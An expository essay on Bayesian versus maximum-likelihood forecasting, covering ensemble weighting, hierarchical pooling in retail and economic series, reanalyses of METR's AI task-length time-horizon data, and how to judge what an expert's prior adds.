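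The weights enter the forecast only through their averages, so uncertainty about them does not widen the forecast distribution. Uncertainty about the variances fattens its tails slightly. For a single model with 25 past errors, allowing for this uncertainty widens the 95 per cent interval by about 5 per cent. MCMC still shows how uncertain the weights are, which helps in deciding whether to drop a model from the ensemble.

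*Improving Bayesian Model Averaging for Ensemble Flood Modeling Using Multiple Markov Chains*, a later study, combines daily water-level forecasts from ten models and is less favourable to EM. The two methods gave comparable weights, as before. But in an experiment with known variances, MCMC's estimates were closer to the true values, and it also did better on several measures of forecast quality. MCMC's advantage is harder to explain, because with flat priors both methods use the same likelihood. EM may have stopped early or found a lower peak, which restarts would help to reveal. Alternatively, the posteriors of the variances may have been skewed, so that their means differed from their peaks.

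A prior can matter more than the choice of algorithm. McAndrew and Reich (2019), in *Adaptively stacking ensembles for influenza forecasting with incomplete data*, combined 21 models that forecast the share of US doctor visits due to flu-like illness. They wanted to update the weights every week using only the current season's data, which are sparse and which health authorities keep revising. With so little data, EM without a prior can shift the weights erratically from week to week.

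Their remedy was a prior that favours equal weights, with a strength set to a fixed fraction ρ of the number of observations. Each update of the fitting algorithm moves every model's average weight a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the way towards the equal weight of 1/21. The prior keeps the same influence throughout the season, instead of losing it as data accumulate like an ordinary prior, because later data are just as open to revision as earlier data. McAndrew and Reich chose its strength using the 2010/11 season and tested it on the next seven. The updated ensemble beat equal weights and performed about as well as an ensemble with fixed weights that needed years of training data. By the argument above, the prior helped by moving the average weights, and uncertainty about the weights added nothing.

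### Pooling and averaging in retail forecasts

Hierarchical Bayesian models often forecast better than separate models for each series, but the improvement may come from pooling rather than from averaging over the full posterior. An EM fit of a hierarchical model also pools information, as when it moved the fourth region's estimate from −3 to 2.4. Measuring the value of averaging over the hyperparameters would require comparing two fits of the same hierarchical model, one that averages over them and one that fixes them at point estimates.

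Chapados tested the effects of pooling and of the fitting method separately. For the fitting method, he forecast each series on its own, using weekly sales of bug spray at 24 shops and of glue sticks at 2,033, and monthly demand for 3,055 spare parts. He compared a Laplace approximation with MCMC for his own model, and both with an earlier model for count data, fitted by maximum likelihood. The average log scores, without seasonal effects, were:

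| Data and horizon | Earlier model, maximum likelihood | New model, Laplace | New model, MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug spray, 1 week | −2.285 | −2.251 | −2.286 |
| Bug spray, 8 weeks | −2.384 | −2.378 | −2.595 |
| Glue sticks, 1 week | −0.872 | −0.830 | −0.835 |
| Glue sticks, 8 weeks | −0.889 | −0.825 | −0.829 |
| Spare parts, 1 month | −8.80 | −4.21 | – |
| Spare parts, 8 months | −38.24 | −4.91 | – |

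The new model usually scored better, but it differed from the old one in more than the fitting method. For example, it allowed extra zeros for items out of stock. The table therefore doesn't show that Bayesian fitting caused the gain. For spare parts, the squared errors of the two models' point forecasts were almost identical, so the improvement came from the shape of the forecast distribution. The old model's average log score of −38 means it gave some of the demand that occurred a probability close to zero.

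The comparison between Laplace and MCMC better isolates the effect of the fitting method, because both fit the same model. MCMC never had the better log score, and for bug spray eight weeks ahead its log score was clearly worse and its point forecasts were also worse. One likely reason is that the model describes the logarithm of demand. If log demand has a normal posterior with mean m and variance v, expected demand is exp(m + v/2), so a wider posterior raises the forecast as well as its uncertainty. A variance of 0.5 raises the forecast by 28 per cent. Chapados notes that Laplace slightly understated the variance, and if the priors were too broad for these data, that error could have improved its forecasts. Adding a seasonal pattern improved the eight-week MCMC log score from −2.595 to −2.362, about as much as switching from MCMC to Laplace did without the seasonal pattern.

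MCMC took about 30 times as long as the Laplace fit, which needed a few seconds. This comparison used one illustrative series and four chains of 20,000 iterations each, so shorter chains might have narrowed the gap considerably. But a retailer with 1,000 shops and 100,000 products has 100 million series to forecast, and only a clear gain in accuracy would justify extra computing time on that scale.

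To test pooling, Chapados kept the full bug spray sales history for four shops and only the last four weeks for the other 20, then forecast those 20 with separate models and with one hierarchical model. The hierarchical model cut the squared error by 46 per cent and the absolute error by 18 per cent. Four weeks of sales are too few to show a seasonal pattern, so the separate models could do little more than forecast a constant. The hierarchical model used the seasonal pattern from the four shops with full records. A plug-in fit of the hierarchical model could have done the same, although Chapados did not test one.

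### Related economic series

Longer series leave less room for pooling to help. Müller and Watson (2025), in *Forecasting Related Time Series*, forecast monthly employment growth in 50 US states, industrial production in 16 European countries and inflation in 17 sectors of US consumer spending. Their benchmark predicts each series from its own previous 12 months by least squares, which for this model is close to maximum likelihood. They then built up a Bayesian model step by step and compared the typical size of its errors, measured by the root mean squared error, with the benchmark's. In these preliminary results, a value of 0.95 means an error 5 per cent smaller:

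| Data | Horizon | Bayesian, separate series | With pooling | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State employment | 1 month | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| | 6 months | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| European production | 1 month | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| | 6 months | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| US inflation | 1 month | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| | 6 months | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The first Bayesian step fits each series separately, with a prior that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Its one-month gains of 2 to 4 per cent come from this prior, not from averaging over uncertainty. A one-month forecast is a constant plus a weighted sum of past values, so averaging it over the posterior gives the same number as using the posterior means of the constant and weights. A penalised least-squares fit could capture most of the gain.

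The second step pools the series by estimating the centre and strength of the prior from all of them together. Pooling clearly improved forecasts of state employment, made no difference for European production, and slightly worsened inflation forecasts at six months. It may not have helped with inflation because prices such as petrol and rent behave very differently from each other, whereas the 50 states have similar dynamics. The full model adds outliers, changing volatility, drifting parameters and a factor common to all series. The common factor accounted for most of the further gain in employment forecasts, because it lets the model use one state's data directly when forecasting another.

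Forecasts of extreme outcomes improved more than forecasts of the centre. Müller and Watson scored the forecast percentiles with a loss function that is lowest, on average, for the true percentile. For the fifth percentile of state employment growth six months ahead, the separate Bayesian models did 8 per cent worse than least squares, but with pooling they did 11 per cent better. For the fifth percentile of inflation one month ahead, pooling gained 1 per cent and the version with changing volatility gained 10 per cent. The full model gained 17 per cent, although its point forecasts improved by 5 per cent.

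In their later summary, Müller and Watson also say that pooling and common factors improve forecasts overall, while the other features mainly improve the percentiles. Fitting the full model to 50 series of 400 months takes about 50 seconds, so computing time is not a serious obstacle at this scale. For inflation, though, a forecaster with limited time would gain more from modelling changes in volatility than from replacing a point estimate of the coefficients with their full posterior.

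## One data set fitted both ways: the length of tasks AI systems can complete

METR, a research non-profit, tests AI systems on software tasks and publishes the results. Several statisticians have reanalysed these results, some by maximum likelihood and some with a full Bayesian fit, so the two approaches can be compared on nearly the same data.

METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled human takes to complete it. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with 50 per cent probability. Kwa (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, tries to correct the misreading that this is how long a system can work unattended. AI systems are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve.

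### METR's two-stage fit

The test in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. METR hires professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. For 29 per cent of the tasks it has no usable measurement and relies on an expert's estimate. The lengths of the longest tasks are the least certain, because only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured times. Each system attempts each task several times, and every attempt passes or fails.

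In the first stage, METR fits a separate logistic curve to each system:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the task's length, h the system's time horizon and β the steepness of the curve. The fit is by maximum likelihood, with less weight on each task in a large family. The same curve gives an 80 per cent horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon was 12 hours and the 80 per cent horizon about 70 minutes.

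The intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples the real data instead of simulating from the fitted curve. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each resample. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 320 minutes and the 95 per cent interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

In the second stage, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the leading systems' horizons against release date. The slope gives the horizon's doubling time, which depends heavily on the starting year: 196 days for systems released since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

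Until March 2026, METR's program also mistakenly subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the log-likelihood. The penalty acted as a prior that favoured shallow curves, so METR was computing a posterior mode. Removing the penalty lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent systems by up to 20 per cent, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026).

Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on short tasks, so a few failures there make it shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

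### A latent difficulty for each task

METR's curve gives all tasks of the same length the same chance of success, but the actual chances differ widely. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, therefore give each task i a latent difficulty θᵢ:

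log-odds of success = αⱼ − βθᵢ

θᵢ = f(log₂ tᵢ) + family effect + task effect

Here αⱼ is the ability of system j, and f is a smooth, non-decreasing curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The family and task effects are normally distributed with mean zero, so the standard deviation of the family effects measures the spread between groups, as τ does in the regional model.

Another parameter allows for correlation between repeated attempts. When one system attempts the same task several times, the attempts all pass or all fail in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if attempts were independent. Without this parameter, eight identical results would count as eight separate pieces of evidence.

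Nguyen and Fithian fitted the model to 26 systems by maximum likelihood, using EM with numerical integration. They define a system's horizon as the task length at which its average chance of success is 50 per cent. They average over the possible difficulties of a new task of that length from a new family.

They tested the fit by cross-validation, splitting the 79 families into five groups and predicting each group from a fit to the other four. They compared the latent model against METR's logistic model with one slope shared by all systems, which Barry had found to predict best among the variants he tried. They used four scores: the log score, the Brier score, and one score each for the 50 and 80 per cent horizons. They calculated each score under three ways of weighting the tasks, and the latent model had the better average in all 12 comparisons.

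A simpler model that kept the curve f but had no latent difficulties also scored better, which suggests that much of the improvement came from f. The gains were concentrated in systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the interval for the difference in score included zero.

The fitted f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, meaning that longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

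METR's published horizons are still a good measure of ability. After rescaling, Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates αⱼ match them almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. The straight-line model ranks and spaces the systems well, but it can convert a given ability into the wrong number of minutes.

### The Bayesian fit

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, also gives each task a latent difficulty, but assumes that average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Each task has its own slope, which describes how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. Moss models ability as a trend in release date plus a random deviation for each system. This combines METR's two stages, so uncertainty about each system's ability carries through to the trend.

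Moss computed the full posterior by MCMC in Stan. If ability grows by the same amount each year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.7 to 5.1. METR's two-stage fit for systems since 2023 gives 131 days, or 4.3 months, with a bootstrap interval from 3.5 to 5.3. The two data sets differ by a few systems, but the estimated growth rate clearly depends little on the method of inference.

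Both fits treat the human times as exact, which Moss warned makes the intervals too narrow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, has since allowed for errors in the human times. The intervals for individual horizons widened by 14 per cent, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor too, so the doubling time doesn't change. The doubling time could be biased if stronger human testers did METR's harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

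### Eighty per cent of which tasks?

Moss's most disputed claim was about the 80 per cent horizon, which can refer either to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to a task picked at random. Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds, and a system's log-odds of success are 1.4 on the average kind, 4.4 on the easy kind and −1.6 on the hard kind. Its chances of success are 80, 99 and 17 per cent, which average 65. The average is below 80 because the logistic curve flattens near its top, as in the medical risk scores of Sadatsafavi and Riley. At 50 per cent, the effects of the easy and hard tasks cancel out, so the two definitions agree.

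In Moss's fit, tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. The fit therefore gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80 per cent horizon of 21 minutes on typical tasks but only 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen ones. METR had reported about 15 minutes, and Moss concluded that METR's 80 per cent horizons were roughly ten times too long.

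A METR researcher replied that METR's curve is closer to the random-task definition, because it is fitted to every attempt at every task of a given length. Hard tasks lower the success rates in the data and make the curve shallower, even though the model doesn't include task difficulty as a variable to average over. Moss accepted that it was wrong to say METR measured typical tasks, but doubted that METR's figure matched the random-task definition either.

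A statistician who works with METR had also built a Bayesian model using the random-task definition. Its 80 per cent horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's, whereas Moss's figure for the latest system was 5 minutes against METR's 42. The statistician thought the difference probably came from how the models treat tasks whose human times are only estimates. Moss's model has a single spread for all tasks, so errors in those estimates look like real differences in difficulty. The statistician's model handles measured and estimated tasks separately and defines the horizon by measured tasks alone.

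The reply is persuasive because the estimates are poor. By Barry's analysis, a fifth of them differ from the true time by more than a factor of four. A reader also learns little about a forecast from knowing that it is Bayesian. Two Bayesian fits with the same definition of the horizon differed by more than a factor of ten, while a Bayesian and a maximum-likelihood fit agreed on the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian also average over random tasks, but using maximum likelihood.

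### Changes to the model and changes to the inference

The 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 is sensitive to modelling choices because the system is near the upper limit of the test. Barry's alternatives all keep a point estimate from maximum likelihood:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 12.0 hours |
| One slope for all systems | about 8.4 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
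| Correction for errors in human times | 7.6 hours |

The last correction adds more random errors to the task lengths, records how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero error. Barry considers the result very uncertain and cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. The correction also brings the models' results closer together. Combined with a shared slope, it gives 7.9 hours.

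All these values lie within METR's 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and most of that interval's width comes from the choice of tasks. A few long tasks can change a system's horizon by tens of per cent. For instance, four research-engineering problems accounted for most of Opus 4.6's gain over its predecessor on the public tasks.

None of these analyses fits the same latent model both ways, so they don't isolate the effect of averaging over hyperparameters. That effect is probably small for the success curves, because the data have 79 task families and, in the regional example, averaging widened the forecast interval by only 11 per cent with 50 groups. A forecaster who wants better horizon estimates would gain more from additional long tasks with measured human times.

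### The shape of growth

The doubling time describes past growth. A forecast also needs an assumption about how growth will continue, which the data constrain only weakly. Moss fitted four shapes for the trend in ability. A linear trend adds the same amount of ability each year, which makes the horizon grow exponentially. A quadratic trend can speed up, a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating trend levels off.

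All four fit almost equally well. The estimated held-out log scores, summed over the data, differ by at most about 6 points, and the Brier scores are practically the same at 0.067. The forecasts for the 50 per cent horizon are far apart:

| Growth in ability | Horizon of one month: mean date | 95% interval | Horizon of 125 years: mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 | Mar 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to Oct 2033 |
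| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 to Jan 2029 | June 2030 | Dec 2028 to Jan 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 to Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | July 2028 to Mar 2032 |

The saturating trend almost never reaches one month. Moss does not define a month, but the dates fit a calendar month of about 730 hours. Under linear growth, AI systems would reach a working month of about 170 hours roughly nine months earlier. Requiring 80 per cent success on random tasks would move the one-month date to October 2030 under linear growth and January 2029 under quadratic growth.

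Past data cannot settle whether the trend is exponential or accelerating. Suppose that the doubling time fell steadily from 5.5 months to 3.5 over the 33 months from March 2023 to December 2025. The best-fitting exponential would have a constant doubling time of 4.3 months, and the true horizon would never differ from it by more than about 22 per cent. METR's interval for a single system is often a factor of two in each direction, so the curvature would be nearly invisible. Yet starting from a horizon of five hours, the accelerating trend would reach 730 hours in 22 months, while the exponential would take 31. To reach 125 years, the accelerating trend would take 49 months and the exponential 76.

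A full Bayesian fit does not solve this problem. It averages over possible curvatures within one shape, but the prior largely determines how much weight each curvature gets, and someone still has to choose between the shapes or weight them. Moss let AI coding tools choose the priors and did not test alternatives, expecting little effect with so much data. That expectation is reasonable for the doubling time but much less so for the curvature.

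When Moss refitted the four shapes to all the available data, including the older systems, they still scored within about 3 points of one another. The METR researcher who replied to Moss had expected the early systems to favour linear growth in ability or a slightly accelerating power law. METR's horizon page also reports that an exponential fitted systems from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola. But the early systems introduce a kink that no single smooth trend fits well, so they provide little evidence about growth after it.

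A second source of curvature is that ability and the horizon are different scales. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, steady growth in ability produces fast growth in the horizon where f is flat and slow growth where it is steep. Their tasks stop at about 30 hours, so forecasting a one-month horizon requires assumptions about the shape of f beyond that point as well as the shape of growth in ability, and Moss's straight line is only one possibility.

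### Setting the curvature by judgement

The AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will automate programming, includes a factor for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. The forecasters set this factor by judgement. Moss's 125-year threshold comes from one version of that forecast.

To see what such a factor does, apply it to calendar time. If the next doubling takes D months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

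D(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d) months

Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, with D = 4.3, the waiting times are:

| Each doubling takes | Months to a one-month horizon | Months to a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 18 | 63 |
| 5 per cent less time | 17 | 46 |
| 10 per cent less time | 15 | 34 |

The factor barely affects the nearer date but nearly halves the time to the distant one. With any constant d below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into D/(1 − d) months, which is 43 months for d = 0.9. Moss tried a trend that becomes infinite at a finite date, and the posterior for that date was almost the same as its prior. METR's data therefore cannot replace the judgement behind such a factor, so the factor is an obvious candidate for elicitation.

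### How the forecasts look in late 2026

New systems soon exceeded the range the test could measure reliably. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

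On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new test includes much longer tasks, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on reporting by The Information. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

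This is high compared with Ajeya Cotra's forecast from January. Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

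Moss's forecasts have held up better. The linear trend, counted back from September 2028 at 4.3 months per doubling, implies a horizon of about 21 hours in November 2026. The new figure of 40 hours, one work week, is nearly one doubling ahead of that. But Moss's trend describes the average system for its date, and the leading systems were already ahead of it. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours when the trend implied about 3. The lead has hardly changed since then, so the new figure alone is not evidence of acceleration.

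A 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months reaches one month in about February 2028, and one that doubles every 4.3 months reaches it in May 2028. Both dates fall between Moss's quadratic and linear means, so the measurements to date do not rule out either shape.

Some evidence for acceleration comes from outside the task data. METR also assessed AI research at Anthropic in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing the research. The assessment covers one company and uses the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, so it does not translate directly into a doubling time for the horizon. Still, it gives forecasters a reason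 to put more prior weight on accelerating growth than the history of the horizon alone would justify.

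## Working out in advance what an expert's prior could add

The data on AI progress barely constrain the curvature of the trend, so forecasters had to supply it themselves. For most latent layers, the case for asking experts is less clear, and interviews take time and money. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) found few convincing examples of elicitation succeeding, partly because a proper test would need many experts and modellers working on realistic problems for weeks or months. A forecaster can still estimate the likely benefit for a particular model before interviewing anyone.

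### Refit under several priors

The cheapest check is to refit the model under two or three priors that a sensible expert might hold, and see whether the forecast moves. For the regional model, one candidate is a half-normal prior on τ with scale 3. It puts 95 per cent of its probability on spreads below 6 points, which would suit someone who thinks the regions are much alike. The table compares it with the two broader priors used earlier, for the five regions and for a firm with fifty regions and the same average squared deviation of 26.8:

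| Regions | Prior on τ | Most probable τ | 95% interval for a new region | Chance of negative growth there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Flat | 4.2 | −14 to 26 | 17% |
| 5 | Half-normal, scale 10 | 3.9 | −9 to 21 | 14% |
| 5 | Half-normal, scale 3 | 2.3 | −2 to 14 | 6% |
| 50 | Flat | 3.4 | −1.2 to 13.2 | 5% |
| 50 | Half-normal, scale 10 | 3.3 | −1.1 to 13.1 | 5% |
| 50 | Half-normal, scale 3 | 3.1 | −0.6 to 12.6 | 4% |

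With five regions, the interval under the tightest prior is less than half as wide as under the flat prior. With fifty regions, the choice of prior hardly matters, so the larger firm need not pay for the interviews.

A different forecast is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. Suppose the firm will enter a new region only if the chance of negative growth is below 10 per cent. With five regions, it would enter under the half-normal prior of scale 3 but stay out under the other two, so an expert's view of τ could change its decision. But if the firm cares only about expected growth, the prior on τ doesn't affect the decision even with five regions, because all three forecasts are centred on 6.

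The same check shows which of several priors is most worth asking experts about. *Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies* applies it to planning a study of a medical test. One prior described the test's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and the other how common the illness was. Small shifts in the prior on sensitivity moved the required sample size between 82 and 130 patients, while equally small shifts in the other prior moved it only between 104 and 108. Any interviews should therefore concentrate on sensitivity. Even those interviews would have changed little here, because the actual study had 150 patients, enough for the largest of these sample sizes.

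### Express the prior as a number of observations

If the forecast does move, the next step is to find out how much information the prior would claim to contain. The *prior effective sample size* is the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior. (It has nothing to do with the effective sample size of an MCMC run.) For a mean, if single observations have variance σ² and the prior has variance v₀, it is

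n₀ = σ²/v₀

A beta(a, b) prior for a proportion has an effective sample size of a + b. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (2019) lists several more cases.

How much an expert's prior adds depends on the data as well as the prior. *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies* reports an expert prior with a standard deviation of 1.70 for the effect of a drug on Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel condition. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 3.5, the formula makes this prior worth between 4 and 5 patients. If the standard deviation is 8, the same prior is worth 22 patients, because each patient then provides less information.

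Many priors have no such formula. Morita, Thall and Müller (2008), in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*, proposed a general method:

1. Construct a very vague prior with the same mean as the real one.
2. Update it with m hypothetical observations.
3. Find the m at which the curvature of the resulting log posterior comes closest to the curvature of the real log prior, with both measured at the prior mean.

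They suggest comparing the number of observations a prior is worth with the planned sample, and showing that number to the expert. If there will be ten observations, a prior worth one is reasonable, while a prior worth 20 would dominate the data. In their main example, clinicians had supplied priors for a trial of two cancer drugs given together. The priors were worth 547 and 757 patients for the separate effects of the two drugs, but only 0.01 for the interaction between them. The first two numbers were acceptable because doctors had long experience with each drug. If that experience had come from trials of about 100 patients each, the clinicians would have needed to revise their answers.

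In a model with groups, one has to decide whether to measure a prior's worth in observations or in groups. Morita, Thall and Müller (2012), in *Prior Effective Sample Size in Conditionally Independent Hierarchical Models*, give an example in which no number of observations from the existing groups could match the prior. Ten groups have a between-group standard deviation of 1, and the prior on their common mean has a variance of 0.01. Even perfect measurement of all ten groups would leave the estimate of that mean with a variance of 0.1. Matching the prior would require more groups, 105 in total with 20 observations in each.

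The firm faces a similar limit. With τ at 3.3, each region's figure varies around μ with variance 26.8, so an expert who claims to know μ with a standard deviation of 1 point is claiming as much information as 27 regions would provide. Better measurement in the existing five regions could not provide this much, because it would still leave μ with a variance of at least 10.8/5 = 2.2, compared with the expert's 1.

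Priors on a spread can be stronger than they look. One of Morita and colleagues' examples is a dose-finding trial with 36 patients in four groups. The priors allowed the spreads between groups to lie anywhere from zero to an upper limit. Lowering that limit from 5 to 2 raised the prior's effective sample size from 7 to 26. In simulations with the lower limit, the design still chose the right dose more often than any other in three of the groups. In the smallest group, which averaged fewer than four patients, the best dose was the highest one, and the design chose it only 2 per cent of the time because the model assumed that this group resembled the others and there were too few patients to correct that assumption.

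Methods for computing the effective sample size can disagree, as Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019) show in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*. For data with variance 100 and a heavy-tailed t prior with scale 1 and three degrees of freedom, a comparison of variances gives 33 observations, while Morita and colleagues' method gives 133. Neuenschwander and colleagues propose a test to choose between methods: after N new observations, the expected effective sample size of the posterior should be that of the prior plus N. Of the methods they compare, only their own passes:

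ESS = E[−(d²/dθ²) log p(θ) / i(θ)]

Here p is the prior, i(θ) is the information in one observation, and the average is over the prior. The formula gives 67 in the example. For a normal prior on a mean it reduces to σ²/v₀, so the choice of method matters mainly for heavy-tailed priors and mixtures. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* recommends that anyone who reports an effective sample size for such a prior also name the method.

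Their formula also shows how much less information old data provide when conditions vary. In eight earlier trials, 513 patients with an inflammatory disease of the spine had received a placebo, and response rates ranged from 12 to 37 per cent. Used as a prior for the placebo group of a new trial, these data provided only as much information as 36 to 38 new patients would. An expert's prior should get similarly reduced weight if the expert's experience comes from other markets or decades.

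### When a prior does harm

An effective sample size measures how much the expert claims to know, and the claim may be wrong. For a mean, we can calculate exactly how wrong the expert can be before the data alone would give a better estimate.

Let d be the estimate from the data and v its variance, which is σ²/n for the average of n observations. Let m be the expert's central estimate, v₀ the variance the expert states, and q the expert's true mean squared error. The posterior mean weights each estimate by the other's variance:

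posterior mean = (v₀d + vm)/(v + v₀)

If the data are unbiased and the two errors are independent, its expected squared error is

(v₀²v + v²q)/(v + v₀)²

The data alone have an expected squared error of v. The prior helps when the expression above is smaller than v, which means v₀² + vq < (v + v₀)². Cancelling v₀² and dividing by v leaves

q < v + 2v₀

Francisco Samaniego and Dana Reneau published an equivalent condition in 1994. Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, emphasise that it is easy to meet. A prior does harm only if it is both wrong and given too much weight, so even a prior estimate three standard errors from the truth improves the result if the data get more than 80 per cent of the weight.

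Overconfident experts meet both conditions. In the regional example, the variance of the average growth rate is 26.8/5 = 5.4. Suppose an expert's estimates of that rate are typically off by 4 points, so q = 16. If the expert states a standard deviation of 4, the expected squared error falls from 5.4 to 4.0. If the same expert states a standard deviation of 1, the prior reduces the error only if q is below 7.4, so the expected squared error rises to 11.5, more than double what it would be without the prior.

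The condition also shows how much overconfidence is tolerable. If an expert's true errors are up to √2 (about 1.4) times as large as stated, the prior never does harm on average, whatever the sample size. If they are twice as large as stated, the prior starts to do harm once there are more than n₀/2 observations, but it never raises the expected squared error more than a third above what the data alone would give. If they are three times as large, the prior can raise the expected squared error to 2.5 times what the data alone would give.

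A simple precaution is to double the expert's stated standard deviation. If the stated prior is exactly as precise as the data and the expert is well calibrated, using the prior as stated halves the expected squared error compared with using the data alone, and the widened prior still cuts it by 32 per cent. If the expert's errors are actually twice as large as stated, the original prior raises the expected squared error by 25 per cent, while the widened one lowers it by 20 per cent. Doubling gives up about a third of the possible gain from a well-calibrated expert to protect against an overconfident one, which seems reasonable when nobody has tested the expert.

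Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014), in *Being an informed Bayesian*, express the harm a prior does as a number of observations lost. In one of their simulations, the true mean is 1 and the observations have variance 1, but the prior is centred on 3 with a variance of 0.25, which gives it the weight of four observations. With 20 actual observations, the condition for the prior to help is that its mean has a squared error below 0.55, and the squared error is 4. The prior nearly triples the expected squared error of the posterior mean, from 0.05 to 0.15. On their measure, which adds the posterior variance to the squared error, using the prior is equivalent to losing about 9 of the 20 observations.

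A negative effective sample size like this can only be calculated after the data arrive, so Arena, Waldorp and Marsman (*What is your Prior Worth?*, 2026) rule out such measures for planning a study. They instead calculate an effective sample size beforehand to find how many observations would outweigh a prior. Collecting that many is a useful precaution when an expert's calibration is unknown, but the prior then contributes less.

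### Put a price on the gain

If the expert is well calibrated, so that q equals v₀, a prior worth n₀ observations lowers the expected squared error from σ²/n to σ²/(n + n₀). The gain is

σ²/n − σ²/(n + n₀) = σ²n₀/(n(n + n₀))

It falls roughly with the square of n once the data outnumber the prior. For σ = 10 and n₀ = 5:

| Observations | Squared error without the prior | With the prior | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
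| 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.82 | 0.18 |

A firm has to convert the gain into money to compare it with the cost of elicitation. Suppose surplus stock and lost sales cost the firm $500 for each unit of squared error. The prior is then worth $5,000 with five observations and $91 with fifty. If elicitation costs $3,000, it pays for itself only when the firm has six observations or fewer.

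More data may be cheaper still. Five extra observations would bring the same gain as this prior, so if they cost $200 each, the firm should spend $1,000 on them instead of paying the expert. Elicitation has the advantage when further observations are very expensive or do not exist, as when a firm sells in only five regions and cannot buy data on a sixth.

Squared error is a crude guide when the forecast leads to a yes-or-no decision. The *expected value of sample information* measures directly how much new information should improve the decision:

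EVSI = E[best expected payoff after the information] − best expected payoff now

The outer average is over everything the information might turn out to be. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the idea in the 1960s, and it applies to an expert's opinion as well as to a sample.

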